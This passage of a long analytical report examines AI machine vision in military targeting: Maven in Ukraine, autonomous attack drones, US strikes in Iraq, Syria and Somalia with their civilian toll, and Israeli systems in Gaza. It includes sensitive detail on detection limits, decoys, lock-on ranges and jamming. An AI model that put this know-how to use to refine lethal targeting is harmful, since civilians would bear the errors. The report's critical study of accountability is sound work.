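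These conditions cause different errors. Snow and foliage can hide a vehicle's outline, which likely lowers recall, so a Russian gun survives undetected. Decoys mostly lower precision.

Tanks with their turrets blown off also confused the algorithms. A model that relies on the turret and gun may not recognise what is left. If engineers train it to accept tanks without turrets, it may start marking wrecks as tanks, and Ukraine would waste rockets on vehicles already destroyed. A useful model has to label wrecks separately, which requires another set of labelled examples. By one estimate in *Point, click, destroy*, training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images.

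The Americans retrained the models on new satellite images, sometimes overnight, with help from Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. They used images of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv, which showed plenty of real tanks in real weather. But a column on a road is about the easiest arrangement of tanks to find, and the same tanks would be harder to detect if they were scattered under trees.

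In 2021 and 2022 the team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, while cloud computing for the effort cost $1 million a month. If the team ranked the algorithms on a small set of Ukrainian images, some will have been kept by luck, and the test scores of those it kept will tend to exaggerate how good they are.

New images can fix much of the trouble with snow, but they help less with a good decoy, which may look the same from above as the thing it copies. To catch a decoy, analysts need another kind of evidence, such as heat or radio traffic. Manson told Hendrix that Maven in Ukraine "still wasn't good enough" but was helpful enough for its supporters to win arguments inside the Pentagon. Both claims are plausible when trained staff check Maven's detections before passing anything on.

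### From the operator's lock to the strike

A small attack drone normally sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. Jammers near the target drown out the radio signal, often in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most. Trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone avoids the jamming, but the cable's weight reduces the payload. Ukrainian developers began working on a software solution in mid-2023, according to Trench Art (2026), a newsletter on the war.

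In the usual sequence, the operator flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the video. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like. In each new frame, it searches near the expected position for the closest match, then measures how far the match is from the point the drone is flying towards. The flight controller turns the drone to reduce that distance. These steps repeat many times a second, without needing a radio link, until the drone hits something.

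The limits follow from simple geometry. Take an invented but ordinary camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, so that each degree covers about 11 pixels. A truck 7 metres long, seen from the side at 500 metres, covers:

7 ÷ 500 = 0.014 radians ≈ 0.8 degrees ≈ 9 pixels

At 100 metres it covers about 43 pixels. With only nine pixels, the software has little detail to tell one truck from another, or a truck from a shed.

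*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) estimates that the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses heavily, can lock on from an average of 300 to 500 metres. The estimate relies largely on Russian examinations of wreckage because the manufacturer does not publish even basic specifications. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition ranges on Ukrainian systems have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 2 kilometres, the truck would be only 2 pixels long on the invented camera, so the longer ranges need a narrower lens or a much sharper camera.

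Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses basic software to follow a target without identifying it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the software looks for contrast and movement and does not classify objects. Once an operator has locked on to a vehicle, the drone continues the attack even if the link fails. It would follow an ambulance as readily as an armoured car, so only the operator can judge whether the target is lawful.

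The lock can also fail. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. Shumlianskyi says some Hornets missed because the automatic system did not allow for small obstacles or could not turn as sharply as needed.

### Numbers and hit rates

Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in about three months, or more than 100 a day, according to an unnamed defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

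Perennial also makes the Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone. Tens of thousands of the V1 model have been sent to Ukraine over an unstated period, according to a source close to the company cited in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026).

Russia's Lancet, made by ZALA Aero, is an older and more expensive attack drone. One operator described switching on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. ZALA has also publicised Lancet strikes on fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering, which is a good reason not to credit software with every accurate hit.

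| System | Used by | Operator's part, as described | Reported scale | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornet | Ukraine | Picks from targets the software has labelled, by one account | More than 10,000 in about three months of 2026 | Unnamed defence source, in Rozouvan |
| Bumblebee V1 | Ukraine | Picks from targets the software has identified | Tens of thousands sent | Source close to the manufacturer, in Rozouvan |
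| Molniya-2 | Russia | Marks the target and locks on | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 | CSIS |
| Lancet | Russia | Selects the target, may switch on help for the final approach | About 400 launches in September 2025 | CSIS |

The Molniya-2 figure is probably the most informative, because every mass-produced Molniya has basic vision software. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, compared with some $50,000 for a Lancet, so the software is not being reserved for special missions.

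These are all counts of drones sent or launched. The evidence on hits is much weaker. According to CSIS's study of Ukraine, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, advertises a similar gain of up to four times for its TFL-1 guidance module, but that is a best case from a company with an interest in the number. The module costs about $50, and more than 30 Ukrainian formations were using it by early 2026.

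A success rate can quadruple only if it starts at 25% or less. If pilots without the software already hit with half of their drones, even a perfect system could only double their success. The claimed gains are therefore plausible where jamming is heavy and most ordinary drones fail, but they should be much smaller where jamming is light.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave Air Force Times a less favorable figure, saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He sells drones with this kind of software, so he had little reason to understate its performance. But his figure is about finding targets, and a drone that is bad at finding camouflaged guns can still be very good at hitting one that a person has marked.

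CSIS argues that recognition software can also see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Ukraine's Defence Ministry told Euromaidan Press (*How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026) that its systems can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Detecting heat requires a thermal camera, but the Hornets that the Russians recovered had daytime cameras, and Russian reports of an experimental thermal one began only in early spring 2026. Russian crews have started painting vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the models, which suggests that they take the software seriously but doesn't prove that the stripes work.

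### Drones said to choose their own targets

Reports often use "autonomous" both for drones that navigate on their own and for drones that choose what to attack. In September 2026 a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew pre-programmed routes on their own. A drone following such a route, to a refinery for example, does not choose its target. Some Ukrainian drones also use machine vision to find their position rather than a target, by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images.

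The strongest published case that software selects targets concerns Russia's V2U, an attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. CSIS concludes that it is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian technicians found a powerful Nvidia computing module in recovered drones, reportedly running YOLOv5, a freely available detection model. V2Us brought down in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, but those recovered that October and November had no modem or other external communication system.

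The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could choose or cancel a target after launch. It doesn't show as clearly that the software chose the target, because a drone without a radio can also fly to a fixed location and explode there. But a drone flying to a fixed location would have little need for the vehicle detection model found on board, so it is more likely that the software chose the target.

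CSIS also describes seven V2Us that left a planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The account is alarming if accurate, but V2Us still had modems then, unlike those recovered in June and July, so an operator may have been involved. The best behavioural evidence therefore comes from an earlier version of the drone than the best hardware evidence. CSIS also suggests that the drones coordinate by recognising painted marks on each other's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

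The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* points out that putting this much capability on a disposable drone costs more and takes longer than adding a simple target lock. This helps explain why the Molniya flies in such numbers with much cruder software.

Ukraine may also be using drones that select targets without human confirmation. According to the Defence Ministry, an operator flies a "middle strike" drone, which can attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front, to a chosen grid square. The onboard system then examines the video for military equipment, marks a target when it recognises a valid one, and guides the drone into a dive. The ministry does not mention a person confirming the target, though it may simply have left that step out.

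Sources conflict on how much the Hornet does without its operator. Shumlianskyi says the software labels what it has found on the operator's screen and the operator picks a target. Janes, the defence publisher that Rozouvan writes for, lists the Hornet's tracker as capable of detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. Trench Art describes Hornets hunting for supply trucks on their own. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* found the software's part in the decision to strike very hard to establish, and reports that Perennial declined to comment on how the drone is piloted. The simplest explanation is that the Hornet has more than one mode, and that the choice depends on the unit and on whether the link is working.

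Shumlianskyi also reports that some Hornets switched from their original target and attacked infantry. He infers that soldiers may be on the drone's list of priority targets. The operator could equally have changed their mind, or the tracker could have shifted by mistake from a truck to the men beside it. That last case would be the most worrying, because neither the operator nor the programmers would have intended the attack.

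The United States has also used the war to test such weapons. According to Manson, the CIA took early versions of two American systems to the region, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an explosive jet ski called Whiplash. Both could in principle find and attack targets on their own. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition on such drones had not been successful.

### "The operator's command"

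Matviyuk told Air Force Times that "the direct impact is always carried out by the operator's command", to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet said it left the final strike decision to a person. A source close to Perennial said the company's Bumblebee was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous".

For a drone with a simple lock, this is true in the sense that a person chose the target, but that person may not be able to change the decision afterwards. A Hornet can dive at 200 km/h, covering the last 300 to 500 metres in five to nine seconds. If jamming cuts the link at the moment of lock, nobody can call off the attack during those seconds, even if a child runs into the road or the soldiers raise their hands.

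Unlike a shell, which keeps to its path, a tracker may jump to another object that resembles its target. This weakens the makers' claim, which would otherwise hold up fairly well, since five seconds is short and gunners have always fired shells they could not call back. Longer lock ranges also lengthen the delay. At 1 kilometre and a cruising speed of 110 km/h, the drone needs about 33 seconds to reach its target. In that time a lorry doing 50 km/h covers some 460 metres, which can take it from an open road into a village.

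The claim that an operator always decides is harder to defend if the link fails before anyone has picked a target. The drone might then turn back, destroy itself, fly on to a fixed point, or search for something to hit. The claim holds only if the drone does not choose a target itself. The Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, but its settings vary between versions. According to the Defence Ministry, its middle-strike drones carry on and select a target. States have not even agreed on a definition of autonomy in UN talks, so a company can call such a drone semi-autonomous without contradicting any official standard.

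This doesn't mean that the makers are lying, since Matviyuk was speaking about his own company's drones. He said that Aero Center wants to use the human element "less and less", and he thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. His present caution appears to rest partly on how much the software still misses, and that reason will weaken as the software improves.

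### Approval and testing at the front

The Defence Ministry formally admits a new drone to service by codifying it, which gives it an entry in the military supply catalogue. Whether units keep using the drone depends much more on what happens at the front.

The minister Mykhailo Fedorov described this approach when he announced an interceptor drone that had shot down a Shahed, one of the long-range drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The manufacturer had gone from prototype to combat in less than a year. Frontline use, rather than peacetime testing, determined which versions survived, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. Software automated 95% of the interception, and the operator clicked once. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because that click could be the whole decision or a formality. Interception is a relatively safe use of this automation,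 because a Shahed carries no people and few civilian aircraft look like one.

Ukrainian units also earn electronic points for hits, which they can exchange for drones and other equipment on Brave1 Market, a state-backed marketplace, according to the office of the President of Ukraine. The scheme covers all kinds of drones, with or without vision software. It should move money quickly towards drones that work, and few if any peacetime procurement offices seem to do this as well. But it gives units a strong reason to report hits and much less reason to report that a drone locked on to the wrong vehicle.

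Testing at the front has a technical advantage over testing on a range because the mud, camouflage and jamming are those the software will face the following week, so distribution shift is about as small as it can be. Russian observers quoted by Shumlianskyi describe the Hornet as a test platform whose makers keep changing the design in response to combat.

Developers cannot get a reliable count of errors from the front. When jamming cuts the link, it usually cuts the video too, so the operator's screen goes blank just as the software starts to work alone. Unless a second drone is filming, the developers may never learn whether the first one hit its target, a tree or a house. The software was built for these cases, and a success rate that leaves them out could be far too high or, if most of the unseen drones hit their targets, too low. If half of the 10,000 Hornets attacked under AI guidance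 and the tracker switched to the wrong object in 2% of those attacks (a hypothetical rate), about 100 drones would have headed for something the operator never chose.

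## US strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, and the record of civilian harm

In Ukraine, American staff used machine vision to find targets for Ukrainian forces. In February 2024 an American official said that the United States had also used it to pick targets for its own bombers. A US strike on the night of the bombing killed a student outside his home in Iraq. Two years later, the US military could not say whether software had helped choose the target of that strike.

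### The night of 2 February

On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in northern Jordan. The United States blamed militias backed by Iran and struck back five days later. In about 30 minutes, B-1 bombers flown from the United States and other aircraft hit seven facilities, three in Iraq and four in Syria. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) reported using more than 125 precision munitions against more than 85 targets, including command centres, intelligence centres and stores of rockets, missiles and drones.

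John Kirby of the National Security Council said that planners had chosen the targets carefully to avoid civilian casualties. Lieutenant General Sims said that the military had waited for clear weather, partly to see its targets. Two days later Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said he had no confirmation of any civilian casualties, according to USIP's *Comments*, a collection of official statements on the strikes.

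Later that month, Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* disclosed the software's role. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for the strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. AI had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, where the Houthi militia was attacking merchant ships. Central Command said it had destroyed several such launchers and vessels that February.

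Moore linked machine vision to a particular night of strikes, whereas Frank Kendall had not identified any strike in his 2021 announcement. She said Central Command had tried the algorithms in exercises for a year, then began using them in real operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

It is harder to tell how much the software contributed on 2 February, because most of the announced targets were buildings. A detector can mark a launcher parked in a yard, but it cannot tell from a roof that the building is a militia's headquarters. Analysts learn that from intercepted calls, informants or long observation. "Helped to narrow down" could mean that the software found a new site, or that it marked some trucks at a site analysts had known about for years. Machine vision is much better suited to finding the launchers in Yemen and the boats in the Red Sea, because they move around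 and have recognisable shapes.

Elke Schwarz of the London School of Economics warned in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that human judgement falls behind when these systems work at such scale and speed. That is a fair worry about launchers, which can drive off within minutes, but it applies less to the 2 February strikes. The planners had five days for some 85 targets, about 17 a day, which should have left time to check each one.

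Moore was fairly frank about the limits of these tools. She said Maven helped to find possible targets but did not verify them or direct weapons at them, and a person checked the result of every step that involved AI. Central Command had also tried software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, but it "frequently fell short" of people. Her assurance that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off" was less convincing, because a false detection with a high score can look just like a true one, and if the software misses a person, nothing on the screen shows the error.

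### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was 20 and studying construction in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. He heard noise overhead that night and stepped outside. Within seconds a missile destroyed a parked car a few metres away and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse, told Airwars that the family needed two days to gather his remains.

According to local reports, the night's strikes damaged a field hospital and killed up to three civilians, as well as up to five medical staff of the Popular Mobilisation Forces, Iranian-backed militias that Iraq has partly absorbed into the state. International humanitarian law protects medical workers.

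The official account changed over the next year and a half. In late 2024 the military judged it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians. The Air Force's chief of staff signed a two-line letter of condolence to the family, dated 29 January 2025, which left out how al-Rawi had died. In July 2025 the Defense Department's report on civilian harm listed only one death, that of an adult man. Anmar said the family received no money from the United States, though the Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing the house.

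Airwars and The Independent concluded in March 2026, based on this admission and Moore's interview, that al-Rawi appeared to be the first civilian any military had admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike. They asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error.

A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

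Both answers can be true, but then the first is worth almost nothing. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that AI was used, after the investigation = odds before × P(no indication | AI used) ÷ P(no indication | AI not used)

If the files have no place to record that software was involved, investigators will almost certainly find no mention of it, whether or not it was used. The lack of a mention therefore doesn't change the odds that it was used. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

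The second answer is also odd because Central Command must know where it aimed its munitions, so it should at least be able to settle whether the missile that killed al-Rawi belonged to the operation. Central Command counted more than 85 targets in the whole operation, and Bloomberg reported the same number for the strikes that the software had helped with. If the software helped with all of them, and the missile belonged to the operation, then the software helped with that strike. A better defence of the answer is that some targets may have come entirely from other intelligence, because Moore's quoted words do not include the number and she may have meant only that software helped with the list as a whole.

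The spokesperson also said that the command had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate. That may well be right. If the car belonged to a militia and al-Rawi walked out after the crew last looked at the street, any detection by the software would have been correct and he would still have died. Alternatively, the software may have mislabelled an ordinary car and a reviewer may have agreed. Retraining the model could help only in the second case.

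Both outlets raise Maven's accuracy as a possible cause. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) applies the figure of under 30% to desert terrain like that of western Iraq. But that figure probably described accuracy in snow, so it is poor evidence about al-Qaim.

### What a record would have to contain

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the spokesperson's answer, "no way of knowing", implies that the military cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. She thinks a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI. She may be too quick to conclude that no records exist, because the spokesperson answered for the task force in Iraq and Syria and may not have had access to records kept elsewhere. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of strikes Maven helped with in those countries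 remains classified, which suggests that someone is able to count them. If the records exist, it would have been more accurate to say that the command declined to answer.

"Did the strike use AI?" is also too vague a question. The software may have processed an image without anybody looking at the result. It may have marked a car that an analyst had already found. Or it may have drawn attention to a car that everybody would otherwise have ignored, and only then did the strike depend on it. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need roughly the following entries:

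| Entry in the record | Use in a case like al-Rawi's |
|---|---|
| Number of the strike and aim point | Ties the other entries to the munition that hit the car |
| Image, sensor and time | Shows what the street looked like and how old the picture was |
| Model version and threshold | Lets investigators run the same software on the same image |
| Detection: marked area, label and score | Shows whether the software marked the car, and as what |
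| Reviewer, decision and time taken | Shows whether somebody examined the mark or waved it through |
| Other sources, each with its time | Shows whether the target would have gone forward without the software |
| Later changes | Shows who altered the label or moved the coordinates |

The time of each step helps show whether a strike depended on the software. In a hypothetical case, a model marks a car at 21:04 and an analyst accepts the mark four seconds later. If an intercepted call had already tied the car to a militia at 20:50, the strike probably did not depend on the software, but it probably did if the call came at 21:30 because the detection had prompted someone to look for it.

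Investigators would need the exact model version because Maven's developers retrain their models, sometimes overnight, and running the current model on an old image wouldn't show what the earlier one did. They would also need the images in which the software marked nothing. If it failed to mark a man in a doorway, there would be no detection to store, and investigators could find the miss only by running the same version on that image again.

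The detection records take little storage. Even at a kilobyte per detection, a million detections a day would fill one gigabyte. Images take far more room, but the military could keep only those used for actual strikes. Keeping the record attached to the target as it passes between units is harder, because a coordinate loses its history when someone retypes it into another system. The Maven Smart System should help, because it keeps those steps on one platform.

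The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since taken a small step in this direction. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. But a note that AI made a product is much less informative than a model version and a score, and the note may not reach the file on the strike.

### Somalia before and after Maven

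Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders can compare only totals. Airwars and The Intercept compared them for Somalia in a study published in November 2026. Manson reports that Maven arrived there in December 2017, at Baledogle, an air base that housed American special forces.

Somalia should have suited the software, because Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone video. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Manson wrote that mistakes there carried less operational risk, which must mean less risk to the Americans.

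Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. The study compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives its main numbers, from which the ratios and the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
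| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also wrote that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible". The headline is true, but it could lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise in deaths, which Shabibi does not claim.

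Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

The higher toll per strike could be chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (1 in 7) harmed civilians in the earlier period, and about 31 of 153 (1 in 5) did in the later one. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least that large would turn up roughly one time in four. The strikes that harmed civilians did not become deadlier, with about 2.8 deaths each before and 2.5 after.

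Three other changes in the same years could each have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Before that, the rules required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more.

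The number of strikes was already rising before Maven reached Baledogle. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archives the work of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number of the year before. Most of that year had passed before Maven arrived.

The looser rules also began partway through Airwars' "before" period, so it mixes about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new. Comparing those last nine months with the nine after Maven arrived would be fairer, because the looser rules applied throughout both. That would remove the change in rules, the biggest rival explanation, though the samples would be even smaller and the contractors would remain a problem.

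Strikes on a new enemy explain very little. The United States first struck the Somali branch of Islamic State on 3 November 2017, just before Maven arrived. But Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts only 15 strikes on the group up to January 2025, compared with at least 213 on al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate that American forces had been fighting for years.

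The rise in strikes does not rule out Maven as a cause of the deaths, because the programme was meant to find more targets. If the software supplied some of the additional targets, the deaths in those strikes are partly its effect, even if every detection was correct. But operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms, so in the early months the software is unlikely to have caused many strikes there or protected many Somalis from mistaken ones.

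The counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars then estimated 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007, while Africa Command admitted two. Airwars' minimum for just four of those years is now 104, so it has presumably added or reclassified deaths since. Some of the difference from the official figure comes from disputes over who was a civilian. In one case, Africa Command classed a dead person as a terrorist without explaining why, though it apparently had not linked them to al-Shabaab.

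New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* adds that several countries operate in Somalia, so some strikes attributed to the United States may belong to others. Still, such errors would have to differ a good deal between the two periods to produce a threefold rise.

A Pentagon list of AI-assisted strikes in Somalia would not be enough to show whether the software reduced civilian harm. If the software cut the share of strikes harming civilians from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 strikes with it and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Airwars recorded 217 strikes there in the four years. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the 2026 war with Iran, in which strikes killed many civilians, involved more than 1,000 targets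 in the first 24 hours. A large enough sample may therefore now exist for anyone who knows which strikes used the software.

### The vehicle at Barisha

Unlike totals, a single case can show how a detection leads to a death. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from work at an olive press.

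According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book for Maven's role, the software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle Barakat was in. The strike blew off his right arm, partly disabled his left hand and killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public broadcaster, but never released the results. Shabibi believes the vehicle that Maven detected was the one Barakat was in. The place and time fit, but the match is unconfirmed. The results of the second review could have confirmed it.

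If Barakat is right, the software made no error at Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that was there, and a tester would count that as a true detection, which raises recall. The mistake, by his account, was to treat an unknown vehicle near a raid as a threat, when the detection gave no information about who was inside.

The commander had troops on the ground and very little time, and a van full of gunmen would have looked much the same from above. But if the software had missed the van, as the human observers did, the three men might well have driven home. Software with better recall finds more civilians as well as more fighters. What happens to those civilians depends on whether the people in charge assume that an unidentified vehicle is hostile.

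### The case that better detection spares civilians

Supporters of machine vision argue instead that it can help protect civilians. Crews who see more can notice a family in the courtyard before they fire, and analysts who spend less time searching have more time to check. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Sims's preference for clear weather rests on the same idea, which is plainly correct, within limits.

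There is a little evidence for it. Maven detected the shepherd in the clip faster than an analyst had. The Army also tested people working with the software in 2021. If the results held in war, wrong targets would fall from about 15 in every 100 when people work alone to fewer than 5 when they use the software.

Fewer wrong targets per hundred does not have to mean fewer deaths:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

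When strikes rise 2.4-fold, as they did in Somalia, deaths per strike must fall by 58% for total deaths to stay the same. Cutting wrong targets by two thirds would achieve that only if wrong targets caused nearly all the deaths.

Strikes often kill civilians even when the target has been correctly identified. Al-Rawi may have died beside such a target. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report on attacks in Yemen in 2025, one of them on a port. Finding a port doesn't require machine vision, so software could have helped the people there only by identifying them as people in time for somebody to call off or delay the strike.

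A detector can do that in principle, but it would need different settings from one that looks for launchers. Its threshold for flagging a person would have to be low, because a miss may kill someone, while a false alarm only delays the strike. The software would have to keep running until the weapon could no longer turn away. Maven's published accuracy figures cover tanks, other objects and detections in general, but not its recall for civilians.

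The military could measure this with video it already has. It could run a current model on footage from strikes that killed civilians, mixed with footage from strikes that did not, and count how many of the dead the model would have marked before launch and how many false alarms it raised elsewhere. Analysts who did not know the outcomes could watch the same clips for comparison. Outsiders do not have the video, so the Pentagon's civilian protection staff would be the obvious people to run the test.

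## Gaza: identifying people and buildings

US Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether software had helped choose the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) is more open about the tools it has used in Gaza since October 2023, and the dispute there is mostly about how carefully people checked the results. News reports tend to group these tools as "AI targeting". The best known, Lavender, ranks people by data such as their contacts and phone use and is not mainly a machine vision system, but others depend heavily on images.

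### Which systems used images

The Canary (2026), quoting the newspaper Haaretz on leaked military documents, describes Israel's closest counterpart to Maven's detectors, software called Server in the Sky that runs on Hermes drones. The software detects and classifies targets in the drone's camera and sensor data, then either keeps tracking them or passes them to a command centre, pilots or ground troops. A wrong label may therefore reach someone who can fire after fewer checks than a planned target gets.

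| System | What it produces | Part played by images |
|---|---|---|
| Server in the Sky | Targets detected and classified from a drone | Central |
| The Gospel | Recommended buildings, tunnels and equipment | One source among several |
| Lavender | A score for each person | No known part in the score |
| Where's Daddy? | An alert when a marked person reaches a place | None known; it tracks phones |
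| Civilian estimates | The number of people likely to be in an area | Drone footage, combined with phone signals |
| Facial recognition | A match between a face and a stored photograph | Central |

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, recommends buildings and equipment to attack. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems, reported that the Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of smaller algorithms. These algorithms analyze intercepted communications, satellite footage, social networks and other data. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the "target bank", a list of targets ready to strike.

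Some of those algorithms analyse images. A former military leader told the Post that soldiers used image recognition to find tiny changes in years of satellite footage that suggested Hamas had buried a rocket launcher or dug a tunnel under farmland. Engineers trained one algorithm to look for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging. These tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Looking for the fabric makes sense because no camera can see a buried rocket, but a farmer might cover a trench with something similar.

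The Gospel's other targets depend less on images. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, says these include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population. An image of a house cannot show that a militant lives there. It is not known how many of the Gospel's recommendations began with an image, or how much images influenced them.

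Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel and that the system produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At 100 a day, the system would have produced only about 2,600 since 7 October. Either its output had risen several times, or most of the 12,000 were already in the target bank and the Gospel "helped" in some smaller way. The second explanation fits better with the account of the Post's sources, who said that the military turned to the Gospel to refill the bank when the existing targets ran low.

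Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts that two days into the war Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the missing targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. It is plausible that AI supplied the targets, but Netanyahu's reply suggests the army might have bombed as heavily without it.

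Image recognition also helped to estimate how many civilians a strike might harm. The software analysed drone footage and smartphone signals. Drone footage can show people in a street but not people asleep under a roof, so it was probably least useful for attacks on homes at night. Phone signals were a poor substitute because, as Human Rights Watch points out, locations based on cell towers are imprecise and Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, which made it hard to charge a phone.

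### Lavender

Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to the Post, a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed their address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The software starts with people the military already suspects of being militants, looks for traits they share, and scores everyone else by how closely they match those traits.

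Everyone else is a mixture of civilians and militants whom the military does not know about, and nobody has labelled which are which. When the software gives one of them a high score, analysts cannot tell from the training data whether it has found a hidden militant or made a mistake. To measure its precision, they have to investigate a sample of people by other means.

Images may still play some part. Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, wrote a book proposing that algorithms use drone footage, phone data and social media data to predict attacks by individuals. But nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is a member of Hamas, the way a person can usually tell whether an object labelled "truck" is a truck.

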